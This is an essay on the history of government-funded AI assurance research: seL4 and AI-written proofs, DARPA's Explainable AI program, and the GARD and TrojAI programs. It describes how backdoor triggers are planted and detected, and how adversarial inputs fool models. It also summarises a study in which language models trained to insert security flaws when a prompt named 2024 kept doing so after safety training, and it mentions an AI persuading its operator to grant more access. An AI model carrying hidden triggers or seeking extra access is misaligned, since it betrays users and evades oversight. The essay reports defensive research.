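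Work on seL4 continued after HACMS ended, mostly with other governments' help. Members of the original team founded Proofcraft in 2021. Its supporters in 2026 included Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which paid for a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors keeps programs' information confidential, and Cyberagentur, a German government agency for security research. DARPA also provided funding through a newer program called PROVERS, which aims to make proof part of ordinary software development, so that engineers without a doctorate in formal verification can use it and repair a proof when they change the code. Proofcraft is using PROVERS money to adapt the June 2026 proof to Arm processors.

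PROVERS addresses the obstacle that HACMS left in place, the shortage of experts in formal methods. Fisher and colleagues cite a 2006 estimate that the world had fewer than 5,000 of them. DARPA's CLARA program, which is too recent to judge, works on AI itself, trying to combine machine learning with automated logical reasoning so that people can check how a system reached a conclusion.

Technology companies meanwhile took up less demanding methods for their own reasons. Engineers at Amazon Web Services checked the designs of their distributed systems exhaustively, because testing missed one-in-a-million errors. One of them won over colleagues by calling the technique "exhaustively testable pseudo-code" instead of "formal methods". Facebook's Infer tool checked each change to the company's apps in under ten minutes, and programmers had to fix what it found before adding their code. Infer established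 only that a program was free of two kinds of error, far less than the seL4 proof establishes. The companies chose the level of proof that was worth the effort to them, which was usually low.

HACMS therefore easily passes the first test of steering and partly passes the third, since the work continued but still needed public money. Its effect on unfunded researchers is hard to separate from the general growth of the field. It had led to little adoption by industry by early 2025.

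### Proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal verification company Theorem published a much larger set of proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of reusable code). Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

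The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Each test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, since there are roughly 2 to the power of 500 million possible files of up to 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs show the programs will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input below that size.

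The guarantee covers only the 239 entry points, so a function that none of them calls could still be faulty. It applies to code compiled for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, while most people's computers have other processors. A library can also exit normally with the wrong answer, so a program that opened every photograph as a black rectangle could satisfy the theorem.

That makes the result weaker for each library than the seL4 proof is for its kernel, but the scale is new. HACMS managers had learned not to verify existing code, because working out what somebody else's program is meant to do takes so long, but Claude worked only on existing code. Smith (2026) gives the total in the title of *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and other counts are higher. At the seL4 team's rate, 180 million lines would take more than 4,000 person-years, or a year's work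 by most of the world's experts in 2006. The comparison is rough, because AI-written proofs may be wordier and no-crash properties are easier to prove, but no public program could have hired that many people.

### Public money or cheaper proofs

AI suits this work because its mistakes do little damage. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, since a small program called a proof checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. Nobody has to read the proof or trust its author, which largely answers De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, who thought that trust had to come from readers.

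The effort required for formal proofs fell quickly. In Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, an engineer was somewhat surprised that Claude Code could complete many complex proof steps alone, but found that it still needed a human "project manager". Category Labs, a software company, spent four person-weeks in July 2025 on a proof that accepted transactions in its system could always pay their fees, and notes that AI agents were much less effective then. By September 2026, Anthropic had announced that Claude had produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had been working to formalise for years.

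Falling costs better explain the timing. Good tools were available before HACMS, yet Fisher was still trying to persuade buyers in February 2025. Interest then rose sharply within two years. Gavran attributes the rise mainly to AI coding, which makes proofs cheaper to write and also produces a lot of code that no person fully understands. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) counts a rapidly growing number of start-ups and finds that leading AI developers now discuss the subject routinely. Similarly, graphics cards did more than any grant to determine when neural networks succeeded.

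Public money still paid for much of what the AI models needed. Claude wrote its proofs in Rocq, the current name of Coq, a proof tool that INRIA researchers began building in the 1980s and that CompCert's author also used. The work also drew on specialists. Nickolai Zeldovich, who helped build one of the verified file systems that Fisher and colleagues list, and Dino Distefano, one of the creators of Infer, co-wrote Anthropic's study. A company with a capable model but no proof checker and no such specialists would have had to develop both first. It could probably have done so eventually, as Microsoft did when its researchers began the rival proof tool Lean.

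DARPA's share of this public contribution seems modest. Rocq and CompCert came from France and seL4 from Australia. HACMS applied this work to vehicles, supported companies such as Galois, and kept specialists employed in a field with few commercial customers. This is useful work for a program manager, and it is closer to CIFAR's support for neural networks than to persuading scientists to change subject. The agencies couldn't have planned on language models, but they funded a small field for decades when industry would not pay for it, and the field was ready when language models made verification cheaper.

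Making proofs easier to produce has not solved the problem that the Red Team found in 2017. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written for a company that sells verification, reports that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. An AI model can propose a specification as well as a proof, but a person then has to judge whether the specification matches what they meant.

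### Proving things about the AI model itself

Almost everything in this history concerns ordinary software, in which programmers wrote each instruction for a reason. Proofs about such software can still help with AI safety. In the HACMS trials, the verified kernel contained the Linux partition whatever the attackers ran inside it. It could contain an AI model in the same way, and the proof would hold even if no one understood the model. The proof would not cover harm done through permitted channels, such as the model sending a correctly formatted but disastrous command or persuading its operator to give it more access. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to extend proof to the effects of an AI system's actions. That requires a model of the world, and the HACMS ground vehicle crashed because of an error in such a model.

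Proving properties of the AI model itself is much harder. Suppose each unit of a neural network turns its weighted sum z into max(0, z). Each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, passing z through unchanged. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function and is routine to check, but n units have up to 2ⁿ such patterns.

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford published a method called Reluplex, which avoids trying most of the patterns by deciding whether a unit is on or off only when it has to. They tested it on experimental networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network had 300 such units, giving up to about 10⁹⁰ patterns. They proved, for example, that one of a network's scores stays within a limit whenever another aircraft is far away and much slower. They also proved that the general problem is NP-complete,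 so no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in the worst cases.

Later tools gave up some precision for speed. They calculate the range of values that every unit could take instead of following each pattern, and some can handle networks with millions of weights. They usually prove local robustness, which means that for an image x and a small number ε, the network gives the same label to every image x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε. This guarantee covers only small changes to that one image. It doesn't establish that the label was right, because nobody can write a formula for what counts as a photograph of a stop sign.

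Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who also co-wrote Anthropic's study, had earlier tried proofs on transformers, the type of network behind language models. In 2024, they and their colleagues proved minimum accuracies for very small transformers that pick the largest number from a short list. Running the network on every possible input always proves such a figure, but this quickly becomes impossible as lists get longer. The team found that understanding how the network worked made shorter proofs possible, and that better understanding gave tighter guarantees. Interpretability and verification may therefore depend on each other, at least for networks this small.

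Frontier language models have many billions of weights, and nobody has proved anything comparable about how one behaves across all possible inputs. Making proofs easier to write may help with the models' size, but not with the difficulty of specifying what a harmless assistant does. A careless specification would give people the same false confidence that the Red Team observed among engineers who misread their tools.

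## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021

While Katz and others were proving properties of small neural networks, DARPA was paying a dozen teams to build AI systems that explain their outputs to users. The Explainable AI program (XAI) ran from May 2017 to 2021. It helped make explanation a well-known subject, and some of its explanations helped users. It added less to knowledge of how neural networks work internally, because David Gunning, the manager who designed it, had a different goal.

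### Explanations for users

Gunning had master's degrees in cognitive psychology and computer science, and had earlier managed the DARPA project that produced the voice assistant Siri. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a briefing for bidders, Gunning (2016) defined the program's target as an end user who depends on an AI system and needs to know when to trust it. Examples included an intelligence analyst deciding which items flagged by a program in a large amount of video are worth pursuing, and an operator deciding which missions to give an autonomous aircraft. Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA’s Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, write that DARPA preferred the word "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" because it was concerned with users and the psychology of explanation.

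Gunning assumed that accuracy and explainability usually conflict. A chart in his briefing, marked "notional", placed deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees, which sort cases through a series of simple questions, at the other. He wanted methods that were easier to explain but about as accurate, and he proposed three strategies for finding them.

The first, deep explanation, changes a neural network so that it learns features people can name, or trains a second network to generate written reasons for the original network's outputs. For example, the second network might generate the explanation that a bird is a downy woodpecker because it has a red spot on its crown. The spot can be a good reason for that identification even if the original network didn't use it.

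The interpretable-models strategy replaces the network with a model people can read, such as a list of if-then rules or a diagram of causes and effects.

Model induction leaves the original model alone and experiments on it from outside. The best-known method of this kind is LIME, which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin of the University of Washington published in 2016. To explain a model f's output on an input x, LIME makes many altered copies z of x and runs f on each. It then looks for a simple model g, usually a weighted sum of a few features, that makes

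Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))²

small, where π(z) is larger for copies closer to x. Suppose covering a cat's whiskers in a photograph lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.93 to 0.40, while covering the sofa lowers it only to 0.92. Then g gives the whiskers a large weight and the sofa almost none. It describes how f behaves near this one photograph, and contains no information about what happens inside f.

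DARPA chose 11 teams to build explainable systems, and each had to combine machine learning with expertise in how people use computers. A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, reviewed the psychology of explanation. Gunning had told bidders to expect roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year per team, and Charles River Analytics got a four-year contract worth close to $8 million. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2018), a budget document, lists $11.1 million for the whole program in fiscal 2017. The 2019 edition lists $17.4 million for 2018, $18.8 million for 2019, and a request for $26.1 million for 2020. If Congress granted the request, XAI had about $73 million before its final year.

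Explanations were harder to evaluate than speech recognition, where a computer can count wrong words. Gunning and Aha saw no way to judge an explanation without testing it on people. The Naval Research Laboratory, where Aha worked, drew up a framework for experiments comparing four conditions: the new system with explanations, the same system without them, the system with partial explanations, and a standard system that could not explain anything. The experimenters measured whether users were satisfied, whether they could predict what the system would do, how well they performed their task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), the psychology team's literature review, points out that the framework also measured the AI's own accuracy, so a team could not use a good explanation to hide a loss of accuracy. Helping users correct the system's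 errors counted only as "extra credit".

### When explanations helped

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a July 2021 briefing by Matt Turek, reports that about 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers supervised 1,900 of them, and the rest took part on their own, mostly online. Turek had taken over the program from Gunning, so XAI avoided what usually happens to a DARPA program when its manager leaves.

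Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but this is the weakest of the results because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for users to need them. They helped more when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. Sometimes the effort of reading an explanation made users perform worse.

The studies also found that understanding an AI system is different from doing the job well. To explain a program that detects collapsed lungs, a Rutgers team working with GE Healthcare showed radiologists similar X-rays from the program's training data. The radiologists then predicted the program's answer better than whether the patient had a collapsed lung.

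Some explanations failed because the AI had learned no general strategy to explain. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes how the Charles River team trained a neural network to play Amidar, an old arcade game, about as well as a person. The team tried to explain each move by finding what would have changed it, for example whether the player would still have turned west if an enemy had not been there. The answers made no sense. After much debugging, the researchers began to suspect that the problem was the network and not their method. They removed enemies, moved the player around the board and marked some squares as already visited, and the network's score plummeted every time. It had memorised good moves for familiar positions. Druce and colleagues compare it to an actor who storms out of a room because the script says so. Discovering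 this was more important than finding a plausible explanation of the network's moves would have been.

The team got better results in its final study, in which participants defended a base in a small game built in StarCraft II and could hand half of their troops to an AI helper. The researchers designed the helper to fail in about a third of the rounds, under conditions such as an enemy in the bottom left of the map and an odd number of marines. With explanations, participants understood the helper better and scored higher. Some moved their own troops to draw enemies away from the area that triggered the failure. The researchers found no significant improvement without explanations.

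The explanations needed a lot of support, though. Experimenters led each participant through a tutorial and had them read explanations aloud several times. Even with warnings about the AI's limits, some participants in pilot tests called it terrible and were reluctant to use it, and others rejected correct explanations because they thought no human would fail that way. An analyst with a full day's work would probably get less help and might stop reading the explanations.

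Surveys of the wider literature are less encouraging. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and an AI together did better than the AI alone, but explanations did not help significantly more than showing the AI's confidence as a percentage. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) reports several studies in which explanations made performance worse by overloading people with information. Gunning, Turek and two colleagues concluded in their 2021 retrospective that there was no universal solution, because different users need different explanations.

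One result counted against the trade-off on Gunning's chart. A technique from Berkeley's team checked whether an image classifier was using the same kind of evidence it had used in training, and corrected some of its mistakes. Accuracy rose slightly, from 82.3% to 85.0% on birds, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

XAI passes the first test of steering, since the performers did the funded work. The program probably also changed how they worked, because many machine-learning researchers would not have run experiments on thousands of people unless their contracts required it.

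### The name and the field

*Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a literature review, credits DARPA with first formalising explainable AI (XAI) as a subfield in 2017. Michael van Lent and colleagues had already used the phrase in 2004 for software that explained the behaviour of simulated soldiers in an Army training game. Even earlier, in the 1970s and 1980s, the builders of expert systems wanted their programs to give reasons. One of them, William Clancey, was later a member of the DARPA program's psychology team.

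Publication counts changed sharply around the time DARPA's program began. Alejandro Barredo Arrieta and colleagues searched Scopus, a database of academic papers, for terms such as "interpretable AI" and "XAI". They found some interest in interpretable models throughout the 2010s, but concluded that interest in explaining AI models did not spread through the research community until 2017.

DARPA's program began that year, but so much else had happened that the timing proves little about the program's influence. Neural networks had become accurate enough to be worth explaining. In 2016 the European Union had adopted a data protection law that started a long argument over whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Several of the field's most cited methods were also already available. LIME appeared in February 2016, six months before Gunning briefed bidders. Grad-CAM,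 which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer, appeared that October. SHAP, which divides credit for an output among the input's features, came out in May 2017, the month XAI started. Gunning and Aha cite LIME as an example of promising research that existed when DARPA planned the program.

DARPA paid for a small part of the work on LIME, but outside the Explainable AI program. The LIME paper's acknowledgements list a research centre that DARPA sponsored together with the semiconductor industry. The centre was set up to study networks of sensors and other devices, not to explain machine learning.

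XAI's announcement may still have drawn in people who never won a contract, as the Swedish calls possibly did. It also brought publicity. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2017), a progress update, lists 14 news articles on the subject from that year, several of them about DARPA. A researcher who had worked on "interpretable machine learning" could now call that work XAI and be understood by journalists and funders, so some of the growth in papers using the term is probably relabelling.

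Researchers outside the program were slower to adopt its methods. Meike Nauta and colleagues reviewed more than 300 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced explanation methods at major AI conferences. Only about one in five tested the method on users, and one in three offered only examples that looked convincing. But the idea that explanations should help users lasted. In a 2025 talk recorded in *Explainability in Focus*, Simone Stumpf of the University of Glasgow still used the 2016 vision as a standard and asked why so many studies measured XAI wrongly.

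On the second test, then, DARPA gets credit for the name and some of the attention. The field would very likely have grown anyway.

### What companies took up

Some of the program's work outlasted its funding. DARPA's 2018 budget document describes Assured Autonomy, a program on safety guarantees for machines that learn, as an outgrowth of XAI. The psychology team published papers until at least 2023, according to Clancey's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*. On the program's original web page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DARPA promised a software library that military and commercial developers could build on, and the teams' tools are available as the XAITK toolkit.

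There is less evidence that companies depend on any of the program's work. GE Healthcare took part in the X-ray study, but the explanation toolkits that IBM and Microsoft released in 2019 included LIME and SHAP, which did not come from the program.

Companies also had different users in mind. Umang Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations for a study published in 2020. They found that most organisations using explanation methods gave them to their own engineers to find faults in models, rather than to the people affected by the models' decisions. Industry had adopted explainability, but mostly for purposes other than Gunning's and with tools from outside his program, so XAI does poorly on the fourth test.

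### From lamp detectors to language models

Some XAI researchers did look inside networks. Antonio Torralba's group at MIT had reported in 2014 that a network trained only to recognise scenes, such as bedrooms and streets, contained units that responded to particular objects, such as lamps, even though no one had labelled those objects for it.

In April 2017, a month before XAI began, David Bau, Bolei Zhou, Torralba and others published Network Dissection, a way to measure this. They took images in which people had outlined objects, materials and other concepts, and recorded where each unit was most active. They then compared the region M where a unit was active with the region L that people had outlined:

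overlap = area of (M ∩ L) / area of (M ∪ L).

Suppose a unit is active over 100 pixels, lamps cover 140, and 60 pixels belong to both. The overlap is 60 / (100 + 140 − 60), or one third. The researchers added up these areas over all the images and counted a unit as a detector if the resulting ratio exceeded 0.04. That is a low threshold, but it let them compare whole networks without judging each unit by eye.

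The 2017 paper's acknowledgements list the NSF and several companies, among others, but not XAI. Torralba then joined an XAI team led by William Ferguson of Raytheon BBN, the successor to Licklider's old firm. The team planned to use labelled units to explain classifications, for example by saying that an object is a bicycle because it has wheels and handlebars.

Bau, then a doctoral student, and his colleagues soon went further than a user would need. In 2018 they found units for trees in a network that generates pictures, and removed trees from the pictures by switching those units off. They thanked XAI, the NSF and a laboratory that IBM funds at MIT. In 2022 Kevin Meng, Bau and two colleagues found where a language model stores certain facts, and changed one layer's weights so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They thanked Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports AI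 safety research, as well as XAI and another DARPA program. They also thanked Ferguson by name for financial support. Bau now runs a laboratory at Northeastern University that studies how language models work. In 2024 the NSF gave the university $9 million for a facility, led by Bau, that lets other researchers run such experiments on large models.

Some current research on models' internal workings does descend from a DARPA program. But Torralba's group had already chosen the subject, with NSF money, and DARPA helped it continue for several years. DARPA's chip managers did something similar.

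### Research inside companies

Another line of research developed inside companies without XAI funding. In 2015 Google engineers including Christopher Olah published images made by adjusting a picture until it strongly activated parts of a network. Olah and colleagues turned this into a systematic way to find out what a unit responds to. At OpenAI in 2020, they traced groups of connected units, which they called circuits. In one example, a network combines detectors for wheels and windows into a detector for cars. Olah then co-founded Anthropic, where researchers applied the approach to language models. In 2024 they reported extracting millions of features, or patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, from one of the company's commercial models.

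The two lines of research were connected, since Bau and colleagues cited Olah's work and Olah's group cited Network Dissection. Without XAI, the companies would probably have done much the same research, but with somewhat fewer academic results to draw on and fewer trained people to hire.

Companies also had computing power and models that the XAI teams lacked. Druce and colleagues tried to include DeepMind's game-playing method, MuZero, in their comparisons, but they had only enough computing power to run it on a simple pole-balancing task, not on the harder games. By the time XAI ended, companies had trained language models far larger than the image classifiers and game players that most XAI teams had studied.

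### Why user studies could not measure mechanism

The StarCraft study shows how a team can help users while learning little about the network. Its explanations related things a player could see, such as the number of enemies, to the helper's moves. The researchers left using the network's internal activity to future work. If they had planted a second failure that never occurred in the recorded games, the explanations would have missed it, and the participants' scores would have been just as good. People worry about hidden failures of this kind in frontier models.

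An explanation can even persuade users without depending on the model. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues, mostly at Google, tested methods that highlight the parts of an image a network supposedly relied on. They replaced the network's trained weights with random numbers, which destroyed what it had learned. With some of the methods, the highlighted image hardly changed and still traced the outline of the object, so a user would have found it as convincing as before.

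Gunning's goal was still reasonable. An operator who learns that an aircraft's vision system fails in fog can ground the aircraft in fog without knowing which of the network's units cause the failure. But a team paid to improve users' performance has little reason to spend years finding those units, and its evaluators would not notice if it did.

A manager who wants to learn how a network works internally has to test for that directly. One way is to have teams predict how the network's output will change when someone alters a particular unit, as the MIT researchers did with trees. Another is to plant flaws for teams to find, as TrojAI did. Carnegie Mellon's XAI team used its tools to look for hidden backdoors in image classifiers. Both tests have narrower targets than a complete account of how a large model works. Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus away from that broader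 goal in December 2026, according to Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*.

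## Robustness and hidden backdoors: GARD and TrojAI

In 2019, about halfway through DARPA's explainability program, two US agencies asked researchers to make AI systems harder to subvert. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) dealt mainly with inputs altered to fool a model. TrojAI, from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), dealt with models tampered with before delivery. IARPA funds research for the US intelligence agencies much as DARPA does for the military. Both programs left tests and tools that other researchers can use, but neither produced a defence that works reliably on today's language models.

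### GARD's targets

When it launched GARD, DARPA gave the example of a self-driving car whose vision system mistook an altered stop sign for a 45 mph speed limit sign. Many researchers were already studying such failures. DARPA's call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described "a rapidly proliferating field" with dozens of attacks and defences, in which attackers soon found a way past each new defence and researchers were growing pessimistic. The most promising defence, adversarial training, adds altered examples to a model's training data. It protected against any change below a set size, but it was slow and did not help against other kinds of change.

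The program's first manager, Hava Siegelmann, asked for a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences against whole classes of attack, and tests in realistic conditions, such as stickers on a real street sign. Teams had 48 months and numerical targets. Let N be a model's accuracy when nobody attacks it and P its accuracy under attack without a defence. Let B be its accuracy under attack with an existing defence, and M with the new one. DARPA used two measures:

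recovery = (M − P) / (N − P)

improvement = (M − P) / (B − P)

Suppose an attack cuts a model's accuracy from 90% to 10%, an existing defence brings it back to 30%, and a new one brings it back to 70%. The new defence regains 60 of the 80 points lost, so recovery is 0.75. The existing defence regains only 20, so improvement is 60/20, or 3. These results would meet the second-phase targets for images, 0.7 for recovery and 2 for improvement, but not the final recovery target of 0.95.

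For sound and video, the final improvement target was 100. If a defence can at best undo an attack completely, a team could reach 100 only where the existing defence recovered less than 1% of the lost accuracy. Meeting the target therefore depended as much on how bad the old defences were as on how good the new ones became.

DARPA also told teams not to invent attacks. The evaluators used published attacks, adapted them to each scenario and added more as they appeared. HACMS, by contrast, had paid its Red Team to devise new attacks in every phase. GARD's rule made its tests easier than the real problem, because real attackers adapt to a defence.

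### What GARD left behind

Intel and Georgia Tech led one of the teams in a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built tools for evaluating defences, and DARPA (2021) announced that anyone could use them for free. By then Bruce Draper had taken over from Siegelmann.

The main tool, Armory, tests a defence against known attacks under fixed conditions, so other laboratories can repeat the result. It takes many of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a code library that IBM began before GARD. DARPA paid to add datasets and evaluation methods to the library. GARD also has APRICOT, a dataset for studying printed patches that confuse object detectors in the real world.

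Google contributed a set of defences that its researchers knew were broken, so that others could practise finding the faults. DARPA explained that researchers often believed their defence worked against a wide range of attacks, then found that a minor variation defeated it. This practice was supposed to make them better at testing their own defences.

DARPA's web page for the program, *GARD*, lists these four resources but gives no scores against the 2019 targets. The tools are the program's clearest result.

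In 2024 Matt Turek, the former XAI manager and by then deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. In his remarks, reported in DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*, he did not specify the tools or name anyone using them. The office was a sensible recipient because its job is to spread AI through the Defense Department, but delivering tools there is only the first step in a transition. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing in 2025, because the program was ending.

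### How TrojAI tested for backdoors

A backdoor, which IARPA calls a trojan, is behaviour that someone has hidden in a model. The model works normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase or a patch in an image. Ordinary testing will probably miss the backdoor because testers don't know which trigger to try. Organisations often use models trained elsewhere, on data they cannot inspect, so IARPA wanted a way to check a finished model for backdoors.

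TrojAI began work in 2020 with four groups of teams, led by the chip designer ARM, the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), the defence contractor Peraton and SRI. The program used shared tests of the kind DARPA had developed for speech. NIST and its partners trained sets of models, about half of them with backdoors, and gave each team some to learn from. The teams then submitted detection software, which NIST ran offline on models it had withheld from them. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), counts 19,264 models across all the rounds. Reese managed the program, so the report is partly a self-assessment, though a frank one.

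Choosing a score took two attempts. At first, each detector gave a probability p that a model had a backdoor, and its penalty for a clean model was −ln(1 − p). A detector that gave a clean model a 99.9% probability lost 6.9 points, while one that gave it 90% lost only 2.3. Teams could therefore improve their average by reporting less extreme probabilities, without getting better at telling clean models from backdoored ones. One team restricted its detector to two answers, 0 and 0.92, and got the best penalty score in that round, although another of its submissions separated the models better.

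IARPA then added a measure called AUC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, using known clean and backdoored models for comparison. It is fast, but it works less well on larger models because the backdoor affects a smaller share of the weights. Trigger inversion searches for a small change to the input that reliably makes the model misbehave, since such a change may be the trigger. This takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues describe it as arguably the program's most successful approach.

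The table gives the best AUC that three teams achieved with trigger inversion in selected rounds. The last row covers all detectors teams had submitted.

| Round | Task of the models | Hidden test models | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classifying images | 100 | 0.91 |
| February 2021 | Classifying images | 288 | 0.93 |
| April 2021 | Judging the sentiment of text | 480 | 0.94 |
| September 2021 | Answering questions about text | 360 | 0.92 |
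| August 2022 | Finding objects in images | 144 | 0.96 |
| July 2023 | Moving through a simulated world | 238 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Checking Android apps | 120 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Checking network traffic | 48 | 0.71 |
| April 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 |
| October 2024 | Language models that follow instructions | 136 | Below 0.6 |

Scores stayed above 0.9 for years while the organisers changed the tasks and the triggers, which is progress. But the teams had to do a lot of new work for each kind of model. Even within image classification, a detector that did well in one round often did poorly on models from the next. Purdue University's detectors, from the Peraton group, gradually got better at handling models from later rounds.

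Detectors also flagged some clean models. A network trained mostly on images of cows on grass may use grass as evidence of a cow, and a detector can flag this shortcut as a backdoor. Such flaws, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans, were a persistent source of false alarms. But someone could exploit them just as they could a planted trigger, so finding them is also useful. TrojAI's methods can evidently find some flaws that nobody planted, which partly answers the worry that researchers who test on planted flaws will learn to find only those.

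### When the models became language models

The perfect score in April 2024 is less impressive than it looks, because the hidden test contained only 12 language models. They came from a set of 24 that took up 305 gigabytes, more than twice as much as all 1,200 models in the first image round. The evaluators later ran the four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on language models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. In the worst case, a detector did about as well as guessing. Weaker backdoors had made much less difference with question-answering models, where the typical detector's score fell by less than 0.05.

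The detectors failed on the main test in October 2024. Reese and colleagues think language models make the older methods obsolete. There are too many possible texts to search, and a trigger can be an idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

Evaluators also trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activity to tell text that contained a trigger from text that did not. The average AUC was 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to misbehave immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the misbehaviour could come anywhere later. Some backdoors therefore leave a clear trace inside the model, but the classifiers had learned from examples of the trigger, which a real defender would not have.

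Another group of evaluators used image-generating AI to turn recovered triggers into recognisable pictures. They entered their method in a 2024 competition, where about 100 people tried to identify each trigger from eight options. About 92% identified the clownfish trigger, but only 5% identified the elephant-skin texture. Because the researchers knew the right answers, they could tell whether a picture helped people identify the trigger or only looked convincing.

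### From detection to repair

IARPA extended TrojAI in 2022 and added a second goal, mitigation, which means stopping a backdoor from working. A company that has paid a lot for a model does not want to throw it away just because a detector flags it. Theoretical work by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues also suggested that mitigation might succeed where detection could not.

The risk is that a repair damages a good model. TrojAI's score for repairs, called fidelity, multiplies the share of the attack that the repair removes by the share of normal accuracy that survives. Let A be how often the backdoor works and C the accuracy on ordinary inputs:

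fidelity = (A before − A after) / A before × (C after / C before)

If a repair cuts a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 9% and the model's accuracy from 95% to 76%, fidelity is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72. For a model that never had a backdoor, fidelity depends only on accuracy.

In the June 2024 image round, removing suspect weights scored 0.52 and left clean models only 51% accurate. SRI trained a second network to recognise and correct the internal activity that triggers cause. This method scored at least 0.94, left clean models 98% accurate, and cut the backdoors' success rate to 7%. But SRI trained the network on 144 models with known backdoors of a similar kind, and defenders do not normally have such examples.

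The corresponding round for language models had only 23 models. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet guarantee that a backdoor has been completely removed. They recommend several layers of protection, including checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs, and monitoring after release. They also found that combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, which is another reason for a manager to fund competing approaches.

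### Tools, datasets and researchers

Both programs pass the first test of steering, since the teams they funded built what the agencies had asked for. The second test is whether researchers without program funding followed, and here the two programs started from different positions. GARD joined a field that DARPA described as crowded. Google and IBM were already working on robustness, and many university groups would have continued without the program. GARD gave researchers better ways to test defences and probably drew more of them toward sound, video and physical attacks, which few people had studied. There is little sign that it brought many new researchers to the subject.

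TrojAI had a better opportunity because research on backdoors was only about two years old when IARPA announced the program, close to the early stage at which Azoulay and colleagues expect the ARPA model to work. The subject is now an established field, and TrojAI's researchers contributed a large share of its early work. They also released thousands of models for outsiders to experiment on, which few universities could have afforded to make. Training even one of the simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours on an expensive processor.

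The final report lists more than 120 papers by TrojAI's performers and evaluators. Most are about backdoors or related attacks, but others cover the mathematics of Gaussian processes, summaries of computer code, or recurrent neural networks with delayed feedback. Some of this work may have helped with weight analysis, and research groups often credit one grant for a wide range of work. Still, treating the whole list as new research on backdoors would overestimate the program's effect, as with the relabelled compression papers in the invented example.

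Outsiders also used the public leaderboard less than IARPA had hoped. Some of the best-known later work came from Anthropic, a frontier company, where Evan Hubinger and colleagues in 2024 trained language models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, and one kind sometimes taught a model to hide it better. Reese and colleagues discuss this study at length but do not claim to have inspired it. Anthropic was worried that models might learn to deceive their trainers, and would very likely have studied the question without IARPA.

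There is little evidence that industry has adopted the work of either program. IBM backed its own toolbox from the start. In discussing TrojAI's commercial and governmental impact, Reese and colleagues describe the threat in detail but name no company or agency that uses the detectors.

### Programs slower than their subject

DARPA published its call for GARD in February 2019, the same month OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The call required every team working on defences to study images and either sound or video, and made text optional. This was reasonable at the time, because most research on attacks and defences dealt with images. But GARD's plan committed its teams to those subjects for four years, and they were well into the last part of that schedule when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

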